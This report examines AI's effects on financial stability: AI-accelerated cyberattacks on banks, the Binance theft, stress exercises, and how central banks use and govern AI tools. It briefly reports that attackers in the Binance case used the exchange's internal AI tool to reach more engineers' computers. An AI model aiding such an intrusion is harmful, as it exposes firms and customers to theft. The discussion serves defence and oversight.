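The seventh action may be the hardest, because the usual tests of AI models soon become too easy for them. Mythos scored 100% on one standard cybersecurity test, so supervisors can no longer use that test to tell whether a newer model is more dangerous.

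Much of the list extends measures authorities already had. That fits the note's argument that AI speeds up familiar kinds of attack, which calls for improving existing defences. The note's most urgent practical advice is to limit how far an intruder can get and how long recovery takes. Separate systems and strict access rules help even when nobody knew about the flaw, whereas a bank cannot install a patch until one exists.

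### Exercises that test computers and cash together

A technical exercise might test whether a bank can restore its payment system within three days, and a financial one whether it has enough cash for a bad week. An exercise that combines the two can show that a three-day outage is too long.

Suppose the same attack disables four large banks. One of them has $4 billion in cash and $8 billion in bonds, and loses $4 billion on each day of the outage. It could last three days if it sold the bonds at full value. But the other three banks are selling similar bonds, so the bonds fetch 10% less and the bank has only $11.2 billion available. News of the outage then increases the daily outflow to $5 billion from the second day. The bank now runs out of money in less than two and a half days, before engineers working to the three-day target would finish.

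Each team's results should therefore change the problem that the other team faces:

| Stage | What technical staff have to settle | What finance staff and authorities have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Which systems to disconnect, and who may give the order | Which payments are most urgent, and how much cash each bank has |
| First night | Whether the backups are clean and complete | Whether clearing houses will extend deadlines, and who can lend |
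| Second day | Which services can run on spare systems or by hand | Whether banks are selling the same assets, and at what prices |
| Reopening | What proof other banks need before they reconnect | How much money customers withdraw once they can |

The exercise should also test emergency lending. A bank may own plenty of bonds but be unable to pledge them as collateral because the system that records them is down. Adrian and colleagues want central banks' contingency plans to cover the supply of cash during a cyber crisis.

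Existing exercises cover different parts of this danger. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems, and it made 28 of them carry out a real recovery test. The exercise tested technical recovery well, but it didn't simulate how problems at several banks would affect markets. The Bank of England's system-wide scenarios cover such effects, but the Bank runs its cyber tests separately. The cyber test planned for 2027 would be a good opportunity to connect the two.

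Japan's Financial Services Agency has run a sector-wide exercise called Delta Wall every year since 2016, with small banks and brokers as well as large firms. More recently, Japanese authorities worked with major institutions to assess preparedness for AI-enabled attacks, which Adrian cited as a good example in July. Starting with the largest institutions makes sense because their failure would do the most damage. But an exercise should include smaller firms too, since attackers may find it easier to reach a large bank through a small firm that has access to the bank's systems.

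### How central banks use AI for defence

The main survey of central banks on this subject dates from January 2024, when heads of information security at 32 central banks answered questions from the BIS. *Generative artificial intelligence and cyber security in central banking* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) reports that 71% were already using AI and another 26% planned to do so within one or two years.

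The 71% is the share that answered yes to "Are you currently using AI systems in your organisation?" A bank that used machine learning only to forecast inflation could have answered yes, so the figure doesn't measure how many used generative AI for cyber defence. The survey is better evidence of what security chiefs expected. Three-quarters agreed at least partly that AI would bring their organisation more benefits than risks, and the benefit they chose most often was detecting threats, at 57%. Only 19% had a concrete strategy for adopting generative AI.

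The security chiefs also expected AI to take over routine tasks and shorten response times, but worried about finding staff who understood both AI and security. They answered more than two years before Mythos, so their answers are weak evidence of how central banks compare the benefits and risks now. The BIS has since started Project Raven, which develops AI tools to help authorities assess how well a financial system can withstand cyberattacks.

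### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. American law enforcement blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, using fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the exchange's own AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026).

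Many people blamed AI for the Binance theft before the facts were known. A day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that one expert saw it as the start of a wave of AI attacks. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Zhao has an interest in this explanation, because a powerful new threat reflects less badly on Binance than poor security does.

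Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Nine days before the theft, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal argued that only this step was new, and that the others were classic methods that didn't require an AI model. Segal isn't neutral either, since Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls.

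Segal's account fits the published facts better. TraderTraitor had already stolen about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos, also after compromising a developer's computer. But an attack that didn't need AI may still have used it. A victim's records of what happened on its computers usually don't show whether the attackers used AI to write their messages or code. The analytics company Elliptic said the laundering of the stolen money was "clearly automated", but ordinary software can automate transfers too. Roberts (2026) argued more cautiously in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI would soon make such thefts worse.

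The theft also partly tested whether a cyberattack could lead to a financial crisis. Binance stopped withdrawals for more than two days. After withdrawals resumed, customers took out a net $4.72 billion, or about 3% of the assets on the platform, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). On the day after the theft, more than $1.3 billion of bets made with borrowed money were forcibly closed across the crypto market. Bitcoin fell to a six-week low but recovered over the weekend, and other markets showed little sign of damage.

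Binance's ability to pay probably explains much of this calm. It raised about $6 billion from its treasury, an insurance fund and reserves, and promised to repay customers in full. About half of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value, and their issuers froze it. A bank would usually be less able to absorb such a loss. The theft equalled about 4% of the assets on the platform, and a bank with capital equal to 6% of its assets would lose two-thirds of that capital if it lost the same share.

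The Binance theft gives only limited reassurance about the attack that worries the IMF. It hit one company, so customers who no longer trusted Binance could move their money to another exchange. If attackers exploited a flaw in software that all the exchanges or banks used, customers would have no obviously safe place to put their money.

### Could AI help defenders more than attackers?

Defenders have some advantages. A software maker can search its own code with AI before releasing it, while attackers may see only the finished product. One repair can also protect every customer who installs it. Adrian and colleagues list other defensive uses of AI, such as spotting unusual user behaviour, detecting payment fraud and deciding which systems to restore first. If AI helps programmers avoid flaws, attackers will have fewer to find, however good their tools are.

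If AI makes both attackers and patching ten times faster, t/h in the formula for the 100 banks stays the same, and so does the share of exposed banks. Defenders gain only if patching speeds up by a larger factor than attacks. If attackers take five days, cutting the halving time from ten days to one would reduce the number of exposed banks from 71 to about three.

Patching is harder to speed up than searching for flaws. Suppose AI finds 1,000 serious flaws a month in a software company's products, and the company's engineers can safely repair 200. After three months, the company has 2,400 known flaws left to repair, and an attacker with a similar AI tool may find some of them. Banks that use the products then have to check that each patch doesn't break the systems that handle salaries and mortgages. AI can help write and test repairs, but a bank still needs a safe time to install them.

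Faster patching would also have done little to stop a fake job interview. Most of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software, and the intruders moved through accounts and systems that the victims trusted. AI can help detect unusual behaviour in such accounts, but the Binance theft shows that a company's AI tools can also give intruders a new route. Defenders should therefore give an AI tool no more access than its task requires.

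If intruders can spread within 29 minutes, an AI system that automatically disconnects suspicious computers may stop them before anyone has read the alarm. But a false alarm at a payment system could lead it to cause the outage that the bank wanted to prevent. A sensible compromise would let AI isolate an office laptop by itself but require a person's approval to shut down payments, with someone always on duty who can give it.

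AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the long run, where software makers use it early and banks can install patches quickly. Until then, attackers are likely to have the advantage, especially against old systems and firms with small security teams. The figures on exploitation times measure only how quickly attackers use flaws. Supervisors could check which side is gaining by asking banks how long they take to install urgent patches for the same flaws and comparing the two.

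## What do central banks and supervisors use AI for themselves?

Central banks and supervisors use AI mainly to check data, search documents, forecast the economy and draft text. In two surveys, almost 90% of central banks reported using it. In supervision, however, most systems are still small or experimental. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only 19% of the 130 authorities in its survey had gone beyond pilots.

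In his July post, Adrian wrote that authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan apply machine learning to securities and derivatives data to spot anomalies, and that the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of Canada use language-processing software on supervisory reports and consumer complaints. He didn't describe the systems, but BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report for the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, explains how several such tools work.

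### Finding errors and odd trades

The ECB looks for unusual entries in the data behind the euro short-term rate, which measures what banks in the euro area pay to borrow overnight. Much of this data consists of categories, which an algorithm first converts into numbers. The ECB can then use an isolation forest, a machine-learning method that makes random cuts through the data and counts how many it takes to separate each record from the rest.

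Suppose 999 out of 1,000 overnight loans have interest rates spread evenly between 1.9% and 2.1%, and a bank reports the last one at 20% because of a misplaced decimal point. A random cut between the lowest and highest rates would isolate the faulty record about 99 times in 100. Isolating an ordinary loan would take about 13 cuts on average. The method repeats this with many sets of random cuts and flags the records that usually take the fewest cuts to isolate.

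An isolation forest flags unusual records, but it can't distinguish a typing error from a real loan at an unusual rate. The BIS therefore recommends a second step, in which experts review the flagged records and give feedback that improves the algorithm. If the experts confirm an error, they can ask the bank to correct it.

The surveillance system at France's securities regulator, the AMF, alerts staff to possible market anomalies. The AMF has reported that machine learning halved the number of alerts by removing false ones. If 1,000 alerts used to contain 50 real cases, cutting them to 500 without losing any of those cases would raise the share of real ones from one in 20 to one in ten. But the number of alerts could also halve if the new system missed 20 of the real cases, so a regulator has to check a sample of what the system does not flag.

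Other central banks use similar methods on loan data. Bank of Portugal staff have worked on detecting anomalies in the country's central credit register, according to BIS's *IFC Bulletin No 57*. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Enhance Credit Data Quality* (Masunda, Peixoto and Pereira, 2025) covers similar work at the Central Bank of Brazil. Clean data matter for financial stability because supervisors need to know whether a jump in risky lending is real or a reporting mistake.

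### Reading documents and checking banks' loan losses

The Federal Reserve's Language Extraction Engine, or LEX, helps supervisors find relevant passages in millions of files. BIS reports that LEX shortens review times but does not say by how much. Such tools combine the documents with expert-written lists of important terms. A supervisor worried about office loans, for example, could gather what examiners have written about them at dozens of banks, then decide which banks to question. The ECB's Athena sorts documents by topic, measures their tone and flags new themes.

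General language models can misread central bankers' jargon, in which "accommodation" means low interest rates, not housing. BIS researchers retrained open models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers. Accuracy on monetary terms rose from 50–60% to about 90%.

Software can group thousands of consumer complaints by bank and problem, so staff notice if many customers of one bank suddenly report blocked accounts. In the Cambridge survey, 21% of authorities were using or piloting AI to handle complaints, but only 8% had fully deployed it.

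The Central Bank of Brazil has a system, ADAM, that leads more directly to supervisory action:

1. Data on borrowers and their loans go in.
2. A machine-learning model looks for borrowers whose lenders have underestimated likely losses.
3. Supervisors receive a list of these borrowers.
4. They can require the lender to set aside more money. If a bank has set aside 2 million reais for a loan and the supervisor concludes that 5 million is more realistic, the bank has to find another 3 million.

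A tool like ADAM could give supervisors the independent loss estimates they need to catch a credit-model error that many banks share.

### Forecasting and payments

Official GDP figures come out weeks after a quarter ends, so central banks estimate current growth from data published sooner, a practice called nowcasting. The New York Fed's system extracts a few common trends from a wide range of data series and produces a GDP estimate for economists to use. The method comes from econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data, so whether it counts as AI depends on the definition.

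Machine learning can also turn text into data. In one application BIS describes, a model picks out social media posts about prices and sorts them by whether they suggest higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. If 400 posts suggest higher inflation and 250 suggest lower, the day's balance is +150. This is much faster than a household survey, but people who post about prices may not be typical of the population.

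In payments, the main task is to find suspicious transfers among huge numbers of ordinary ones. Banks mostly use fixed rules, such as an alert for any large cash deposit, and often 95% or more of money-laundering alerts are false. Each bank also sees only the transfers it sends or receives, so if criminals move money from bank A to bank B and then to bank C, none of the three sees the whole chain.

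BIS's Project Aurora tested a way around this by combining encrypted payment data from several institutions and countries. A model designed for networks then searched the data for suspicious groups of accounts. It found up to three times as many complex laundering cases as the usual rules, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. If the usual rules produced 10,000 alerts, of which 500 were real, achieving both of Aurora's best results would mean 1,500 real cases and 1,900 false alarms. The share of alerts that were real would rise from 5% to 44%.

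However, those results come from synthetic data, and real criminals would change their methods to avoid the model. Authorities would have to deal with data protection laws and incompatible data formats. Experiments with real data from Canada's high-value payment system also point to better detection of unusual payments.

### Why the surveys disagree

The Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, surveyed its members between September and November 2024 and found that 88% used generative AI (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*). *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), by the SEACEN Centre, a research and training body for Asian central banks, reports that 89% of respondents used AI tools. But in a 2025 survey by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and public investors,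 61% said AI was not yet meaningfully supporting their operations (OMFIF, *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma*).

| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Fisher Committee, late 2024 | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | Any use of generative AI | 88% yes |
| Irving Fisher Committee, late 2024 | The same central banks | Several AI uses in full production | 25% yes |
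| SEACEN, published January 2026 | 19 Asia-Pacific central banks and monetary authorities | Any active use of AI, including pilots | 89% yes |
| OMFIF, 2025 | Central banks, about managing their reserves | Meaningful support for operations | 61% not yet |
| Cambridge, October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 regulators and supervisors | AI beyond the pilot stage | 19% yes |

The department a survey asks about matters much more than the survey's date. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because the Irving Fisher Committee's survey is the oldest and has almost the highest figure. OMFIF asked about reserves, which are the foreign currency, bonds and gold that a central bank holds partly to defend its own currency. In SEACEN's survey, 79% of respondents used AI in their IT departments but only 26% used it in reserve management, which is lower than the remaining 39% in OMFIF's survey.

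The surveys also define use differently. The SEACEN Centre counted pilots, small departmental projects and even expert systems, which follow rules written by people. One respondent that formally used AI only as a coding assistant for IT staff counts as much towards the 89% as a central bank that uses AI in forecasting, supervision and payments. The answers aren't fully consistent either, as 17 institutions said they actively used AI tools but 18 reported using AI for economic analysis and forecasting.

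SEACEN also heard from only 19 of the 33 institutions it approached, and 17 of those used AI. If none of the other 14 did, the share across all 33 would be 52%. That is an extreme assumption, but non-users may have been less likely to reply, as in the surveys of financial firms.

Richer countries are further ahead in adopting AI. In the Cambridge survey, 31% of authorities in advanced economies were scaling up AI, compared with 9% elsewhere. OMFIF found in its 2026 survey that 89% of central banks in developed economies had some form of AI, compared with 44% in emerging markets. These figures can't be compared directly with the 61% from 2025, because "some form" of AI is a much looser criterion than meaningful support.

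The Cambridge figures are the most useful for judging financial stability because they show what authorities use AI for. Market surveillance was the most common use, but only 9% of authorities had fully deployed AI for it, and 4% had fully deployed it to monitor systemic risk.

### What generative AI changed in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI made the technology useful to ordinary staff, not just data specialists. The share of supervisors that use AI in their work rose from 24% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*. The 2026 figure comes from only 35 institutions, and the sample may have changed since 2025, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

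Supervisors most commonly use AI to summarise and prepare documents, and about 46% use it for data analysis, according to Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026*. They handle a lot of text, and a large language model can summarise an inspection report without special training, whereas an older system might have needed hundreds of labelled examples for each new task. The summary may still contain confidently worded errors, so someone has to check it.

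Much of this growth is therefore in office work rather than in new ways of detecting risk. SupTech was already common before generative AI. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* reports that 21 of 33 supervisors used it in 2025, nearly all to collect and validate data, and that far fewer used AI.

Authorities seem to need experience with AI before they use it for harder tasks. World Bank staff write in a note for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that basic tools for drafting and summarising have spread widely among authorities in emerging and developing economies. Those using generative AI for more demanding work, such as analysing complaints or assessing compliance, had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years.

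Central bank economists rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*.

AI agents may next take over part of the checking. *Enhancing anomaly detection in financial markets with an LLM-based multi-agent framework* (2025) proposes a team of AI agents to verify alerts about unusual market data, which people now do by hand. This could save a lot of time but would also remove some of the human review that makes today's systems safer. The BIS expects most central banks to use AI assistants in the near term and to prepare for agents that handle narrow tasks later.

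### The decisions central banks keep for people

Reserve managers are among the most cautious users. OMFIF's working group spoke to ten central banks in Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most institutions use AI only for low-risk jobs such as scanning market news, flagging anomalies and summarising reports, and keep it out of decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences.

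The central banks with the most advanced AI were also the most worried. They had seen how often it misread unusual situations, which is when reserves matter most, for example during a run on the currency. They also feared cyberattacks, which could expose their trading plans. If traders learned that a central bank was about to sell $5 billion of bonds, they could sell first and lower the price it received. Reserve managers expected AI to have only a moderate effect on their work over the following year, according to Central Banking's *Managers predict moderate AI impact on reserves*.

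Some central banks use AI to inform interest rate decisions, but only for analysis. In SEACEN's survey, 47% of respondents used AI tools in their monetary policy departments. In BIS's examples, models estimate growth, track inflation expectations or break inflation down into its causes, but none sets the interest rate.

There are good reasons for this beyond caution. A committee that meets eight times a year makes only 80 decisions in a decade, which gives a model little to learn from, and each decision affects inflation only after a long delay. A central bank also has to explain its decisions to the public, which would be hard if it couldn't say why its model forecast a rise in inflation.

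Crisis warnings have a similar problem, because crises are rare. Suppose a crisis starts in 2% of quarters, and a model gives a warning before 90% of crises but also in 10% of quiet quarters. A crisis would follow only about 16% of its warnings. Such a warning is a good reason to investigate, but not to make every bank raise capital automatically.

Supervisors also make little use of AI in deciding which firms may operate. Only 15% in the Cambridge survey were using or piloting it for "fit and proper" checks, which assess whether people are suitable to own or run a financial firm, and 9% for approving products or services. These decisions depend largely on judgment, and a rejected applicant can demand an explanation. Authorities are more open to using AI to identify what they should investigate. Of the 23 that answered a question about scanning for emerging risks, four were using or piloting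 AI for it and another seven expected to deploy it within three years.

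## How should a central bank govern its own AI?

In July, Adrian endorsed the principle that AI should support supervisors' judgment and not replace it. In practice, the person who approves the tool's output needs enough time and information to disagree with it, and someone also has to check cases the tool didn't flag.

Two papers give non-binding advice on most of the details. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), prepared by a task force from seven central banks, including those of the US, Canada and Brazil, is mainly about who should be responsible for what. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities* (2025), by IMF staff members Bains, Conde and colleagues, sets out a more technical method for running a project.

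Central banks started using AI faster than they wrote rules for it. Araujo and colleagues report that only 35% of central banks in the Irving Fisher Committee's late-2024 survey had a policy on AI, although most were already using generative AI. About half of the surveyed central banks in emerging economies had no AI guidelines.

### The ten actions

The BIS task force recommends that a central bank:

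1. set up a senior AI committee with members from different fields, or give the job to an existing one
2. agree on principles for responsible use
3. write a framework for AI projects and update existing rules
4. keep an inventory of its AI tools
5. map which processes could use AI and whom this would affect
6. assess risks and controls before testing or launch
7. monitor the tools regularly
8. report anomalies and incidents to the committee
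9. train staff
10. keep reviewing the framework.

Most of the advice on governing AI adapts controls central banks already have. For example, both BIS and the IMF staff recommend the "three lines of defence". In this model, the department that uses a tool manages its risks, separate risk and compliance staff set standards and challenge the department, and internal auditors check both.

To apply the advice to one tool, suppose a supervisor receives 10,000 filings a year from financial firms. About 100 have a real problem, such as understated loan losses. Staff propose an AI tool that would read every filing and flag suspicious ones for a person to check.

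### Approval and risk rating

Bains and colleagues want the team to start by stating the tool's goal, how the team will measure results and what it expects from the project. They advise authorities to choose modest projects first.

They also recommend four yes-or-no questions that two researchers designed for big-data projects. Does the authority have valuable and rare data? Can its staff use the data to create solutions? Can its technology deliver a solution? Is the solution legal and ethical? Each yes earns a point. A score of four means the project will probably succeed, three means it needs critical changes, and zero means the authority should drop it. But an illegal tool with good data, staff and technology would also score three, so treating a "no" on law and ethics as a veto would be safer.

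The BIS rates a tool's risk mainly by the sensitivity of the information the model learns from, reads or produces, while Bains and colleagues rate it by the tool's impact. They would let a department take responsibility for a low-impact tool, but suggest that a board committee approve a high-impact one.

BIS would therefore rate a program that translates confidential inspection notes as high-risk, while the IMF staff would rate it as low-risk. If the filings tool read only published accounts, BIS would rate it low, but the IMF staff would rate it high because it would influence which banks supervisors investigate. A central bank could use both ratings and let the higher one determine who has to approve the tool. BIS is also stricter about lower-risk uses, since it wants extra validation and authorisation for any that involve generative AI.

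In the Irving Fisher Committee's survey, individual departments had developed 68% of AI projects, and only 39% of central banks had a central structure for governing AI. A department knows its own needs and can move quickly. But people outside the department can't challenge a tool's risk rating if they don't know the tool exists.

### Data access and confidentiality

Most filings contain confidential information, and a public chatbot may store what users type and use it for training. The BIS suggests blocking public models except for harmless tasks, running AI tools on separate networks, and checking network traffic for tools that staff use without permission. It also warns against giving a tool more access than it needs, so a program that only has to read documents should not be able to delete them.

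Three-quarters of central banks in the Irving Fisher Committee's survey already restricted AI tools, for example with web filters or by allowing confidential data only on internal systems, often without internet access. However, *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 supervisory authorities and found wide use of publicly available tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek for drafting, translating and summarising. Much of that material may be public, so this isn't necessarily a breach, but it shows why staff need clear rules on which documents they may upload.

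Bains and colleagues put more weight on making data usable. They recommend a single repository for the whole authority, since data scattered across departments can bias a model. They also discuss ways to hide identities, but caution that people may still be identifiable after an authority removes their names. A single repository would help the filings tool compare a bank's accounts with its past inspections. But a breach would expose more data, which makes BIS's limits on access more important.

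### Testing the tool

In tests, the filings tool catches 95% of filings with problems and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Whether this performance is good depends on how the central bank measures it.

Accuracy, the share of all filings that the tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The tool gets 95 of the 100 problem filings and 9,405 of the 9,900 sound ones right, so it is 95% accurate. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss all 100 problem filings.

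The tool's final test should contain problem filings about as often as they occur in practice. Because problems are rare, Bains and colleagues suggest samples that give equal weight to problem cases and ordinary ones. Such samples can help a model learn, but they make its flags look far too reliable. In a sample of 100 problem filings and 100 sound ones, the tool would raise 100 flags, and 95 would be right. Among the real 10,000 filings, only about one flag in six would be right.

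The IMF staff also recommend challenger models, which get the same data as the main model so that analysts can compare the results. According to a 2019 paper they cite, Canada's financial intelligence agency was developing one for its work on money laundering. For the filings tool, the challenger could be a simple set of hand-written rules. If the rules found almost as many problems as the tool, the central bank would have little reason to use the more complicated option.

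BIS says less about statistical methods and more about who should test AI tools. The department that owns a tool should check it for robustness and bias, and risk staff should challenge the results. Prenio adds that the supervisors who will use a tool should help test and improve it, which could also make them more willing to use it.

### Explaining the output

Bains and colleagues prefer simple models even if they predict less well. Software can help explain a complex model, but its explanations may be inconsistent or rest on false assumptions. If nobody can explain a complex model well enough, an authority should consider whether to use it at all. The BIS more bluntly advises central banks to use only AI results they can explain. It also wants staff to label work done with generative AI.

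Following this advice could mean missing more problem filings. Suppose a simple model catches 85 of the 100 problem filings, ten fewer than the complex one. If the tool only decides which filings a person reads first, the extra ten are probably worth more than a full explanation, because the reader can find the evidence in the filing. But when a model estimates a bank's losses in a stress test, nobody can look up the right answer, so supervisors need to understand how the model reached its estimate. Bains and colleagues also ask for more explanation in such high-stakes uses.

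### Human sign-off and over-reliance

In a normal year, the filings tool raises 590 flags. Of these, 95 are right and 495 are false alarms. It misses five problems among the 9,410 filings it doesn't flag.

Supervisors can rely on the tool too much in two ways. They may accept a false alarm without checking it, which wastes time and could lead them to treat a sound bank unfairly. They may also assume that an unflagged filing is fine. That is reasonable for any single filing, because the chance of a problem falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. But if supervisors assume it about every unflagged filing, they won't find the five problems the tool missed.

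The opposite mistake is to ignore the tool. After a run of false alarms, a tired reviewer may start dismissing flags too quickly. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one in five of the correct flags, they would miss 19 problems, almost four times as many as the tool missed.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people often fail to correct a machine's errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

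Supervisors may do better than this, because they can usually take more time and ask the bank for more information. The BIS and the IMF staff don't report a comparable test with supervisors, so their advice doesn't show how many errors a human sign-off would catch. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* reports a similar concern among the Cambridge survey's researchers that regulators may not be equipped to handle the limits of human oversight.

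Supervisors don't yet seem to depend heavily on generative AI. In Prenio's survey, 12 of the 42 authorities were using it for supervision, and only one had a tool that staff needed to complete a task. The most common problems were inaccurate output and staff reluctant to use the tools. Over-reliance is more likely to become a problem as the tools improve, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

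BIS wants experts to treat AI output as a draft and review it. A central bank can find out whether they really do:

- Reviewers could assess some filings before they see whether the tool flagged them.
- Managers could add a few filings with known problems to the unflagged pile and count how many the reviewers find.
- Staff could read a random sample of unflagged filings.

If staff read a random sample of 500 of the 9,410 unflagged filings, they have only about a 24% chance of finding even one of the five missed problems. If the tool got worse and missed 50 problems, the chance would be about 93%. Random checks can therefore reveal a serious decline in the tool but would probably miss a small one, so staff should also read the largest banks' filings in full, whether or not the tool flags them.

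### Why a tool can fail in a crisis

Adrian warned that over-reliance on automated output can create blind spots during stress. The filings tool has the same weakness as a credit model trained only on good years, because a crisis can change both the banks and the problems they face. For example, if banks let struggling borrowers postpone payments, few loans will be overdue, and a tool that relies mainly on overdue loans as a warning sign will flag few problems.

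The table compares a normal year with an invented crisis year in which problems are more common, the tool catches fewer of them, and more sound banks look unusual.

| | Normal year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with a real problem | 100 | 600 |
| Share of problems the tool catches | 95% | 70% |
| Share of sound filings it wrongly flags | 5% | 15% |
| Total flags | 590 | 1,830 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 420 |
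| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 23% |
| Missed problems | 5 | 180 |

The tool misses 36 times as many problems, and reviewers have three times as many flags to check just when they are busiest. A manager who looked only at the share of flags that were correct would think the tool had improved, because that share rises from 16% to 23%. BIS says central banks should prohibit practices such as publishing AI-generated documents without proper review "due to urgency", which staff would be most tempted to do in a crisis.

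Both sets of advice call for monitoring data drift, meaning changes in the data that can make a model less reliable. One measure that Bains and colleagues mention, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares the training data with new data:

D = the largest value of |F<sub>new</sub>(x) − F<sub>training</sub>(x)|

F(x) is the share of banks at or below level x. Suppose 20% of banks in the training data held cash worth less than 15% of their deposits, and 55% do now. The gap at that level is 35 percentage points, so D is at least 0.35. A large D is a reason to check the tool, but it doesn't prove the tool wrong. A small D can also be misleading. In the example of postponed payments, the figures for overdue loans might hardly change even though they have become a much weaker sign of a bank's health.

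Retraining the model may not help quickly enough, because supervisors learn which filings had real problems only after investigating. Until then, they may have to go back to reading the most important filings themselves.

### Monitoring and shutdown

For a high-impact tool, Bains and colleagues want the inventory to record its purpose, limits and assumptions, as well as who validated it and when. BIS makes the institution as a whole responsible for more of the follow-up, with risk staff reporting to the AI committee and the central bank investigating the cause of any breach or fault.

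Neither source gives a full procedure for retiring a tool, and none of BIS's ten actions covers retirement. Bains and colleagues come closest, recommending that the department using a tool check whether it still serves its purpose and is worth its cost, and that there be exit plans for tools from outside suppliers.

When the central bank approves the filings tool, it could name the person who may switch the tool off and set limits that trigger a review, such as two missed problems in the random sample. The central bank should keep past results and the version of the model that produced them, in case a bank challenges a decision years later.

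A central bank can easily switch off a tool only if its staff can still do the work without it. Some central banks in the Irving Fisher Committee's survey reported measures to stop over-reliance on AI from eroding staff knowledge. Reading some filings without the tool every year would help supervisors keep up their skills, and they already have to do this for the random sample.

### Buying or building

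A central bank can often introduce a tool more quickly if it buys one, but it can adapt a tool more closely to its needs if it builds its own. Araujo and colleagues describe a similar choice between closed and open models. Closed models may be easier to deploy and maintain, but open models can cost less and make a central bank less dependent on the supplier.

BIS considers everyday use of established outside services generally less risky than new AI projects, because the services are stable and predictable. This is reasonable for a translation program but less convincing for the filings tool. A supplier may update its model after the central bank has tested it, and even a better model might flag different filings. The contract should therefore require notice of each update, and the central bank should repeat its tests before accepting it.

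Cloud services can give a central bank computing power without a large initial investment, but a tool built with one provider's software can be hard to move elsewhere. The Bank of Korea instead runs its own generative model on an isolated internal network, according to Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the financial data company S&P Global about supervisors' use of AI. This protects confidential data well, but smaller central banks may not have the staff or money to do the same.

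A sensible compromise is to buy tools for ordinary text and public data, and to run an open model internally for confidential filings. A central bank that can't maintain its own model safely may be better off using a supplier under a strict contract.

### Scarce specialists and outside help

Central banks in the Irving Fisher Committee's survey said a shortage of skills was the biggest barrier to adopting AI. If an authority can fill only a few roles, Bains and colleagues would start with a supervisor who knows what the tool is for, a data scientist and a software engineer. But in such a small team, the people who build the tool may be the only ones who can check it.

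Outside experts, whose help Adrian suggested, could provide the independent check. They might come from universities, other central banks or consultancies, though a consultancy might also advise banks that the central bank supervises. The central bank would have to rule out such conflicts of interest and limit what confidential data the experts see.

External staff also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Most of the large AI projects in the Irving Fisher Committee's survey involved such staff and lasted less than two years, but the tools may stay in use for much longer. Bains and colleagues therefore want every project to include a plan for passing on knowledge. They also recommend a career path for data specialists, so that the people an authority trains have a reason to stay.

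### Do supervisors share banks' blind spots?

Supervisors and banks often use the same AI suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of all respondents and 76% of industry respondents relied on OpenAI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

Suppose banks use AI to check their filings, and it misses 50 out of 1,000 errors. If the supervisor's tool also misses 5% of errors, but for unrelated reasons, only two or three get past both checks. If the banks and the supervisor use the same model and it misses the same errors for both, all 50 get through.

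The real overlap is probably somewhere in between. The survey figures don't show what each organisation uses OpenAI's models for, and the same model can give different answers when given different data and instructions. Switching to another developer may not be enough. In the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues, models from different companies were about as similar as models from the same company.

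A check that works differently, such as a comparison with past recessions or a visit by inspectors who read a sample of loan files, offers better protection. Using the same model as a bank also has an advantage, because supervisors who see its errors in their own work will know what to look for in the bank's.

### The cost of too much caution

Fernández and colleagues argue that slow adoption could leave supervisors less able to judge banks' AI and to spot fast-moving risks. In the surveys they cite, 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed generative AI, while 2% of authorities had lasting deployments. The surveys also found that 54% of authorities lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models.

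Digital Transformation Solutions, one of the organisations behind their article, runs a technology platform for governments and may benefit if authorities adopt more AI. The 30% and 2% also come from differently worded answers, so the true gap may be smaller. Fernández and colleagues accept that supervisors don't need to match banks' technology. For example, an authority can require a bank to pay for an independent test of its model even if the authority doesn't use a similar one.

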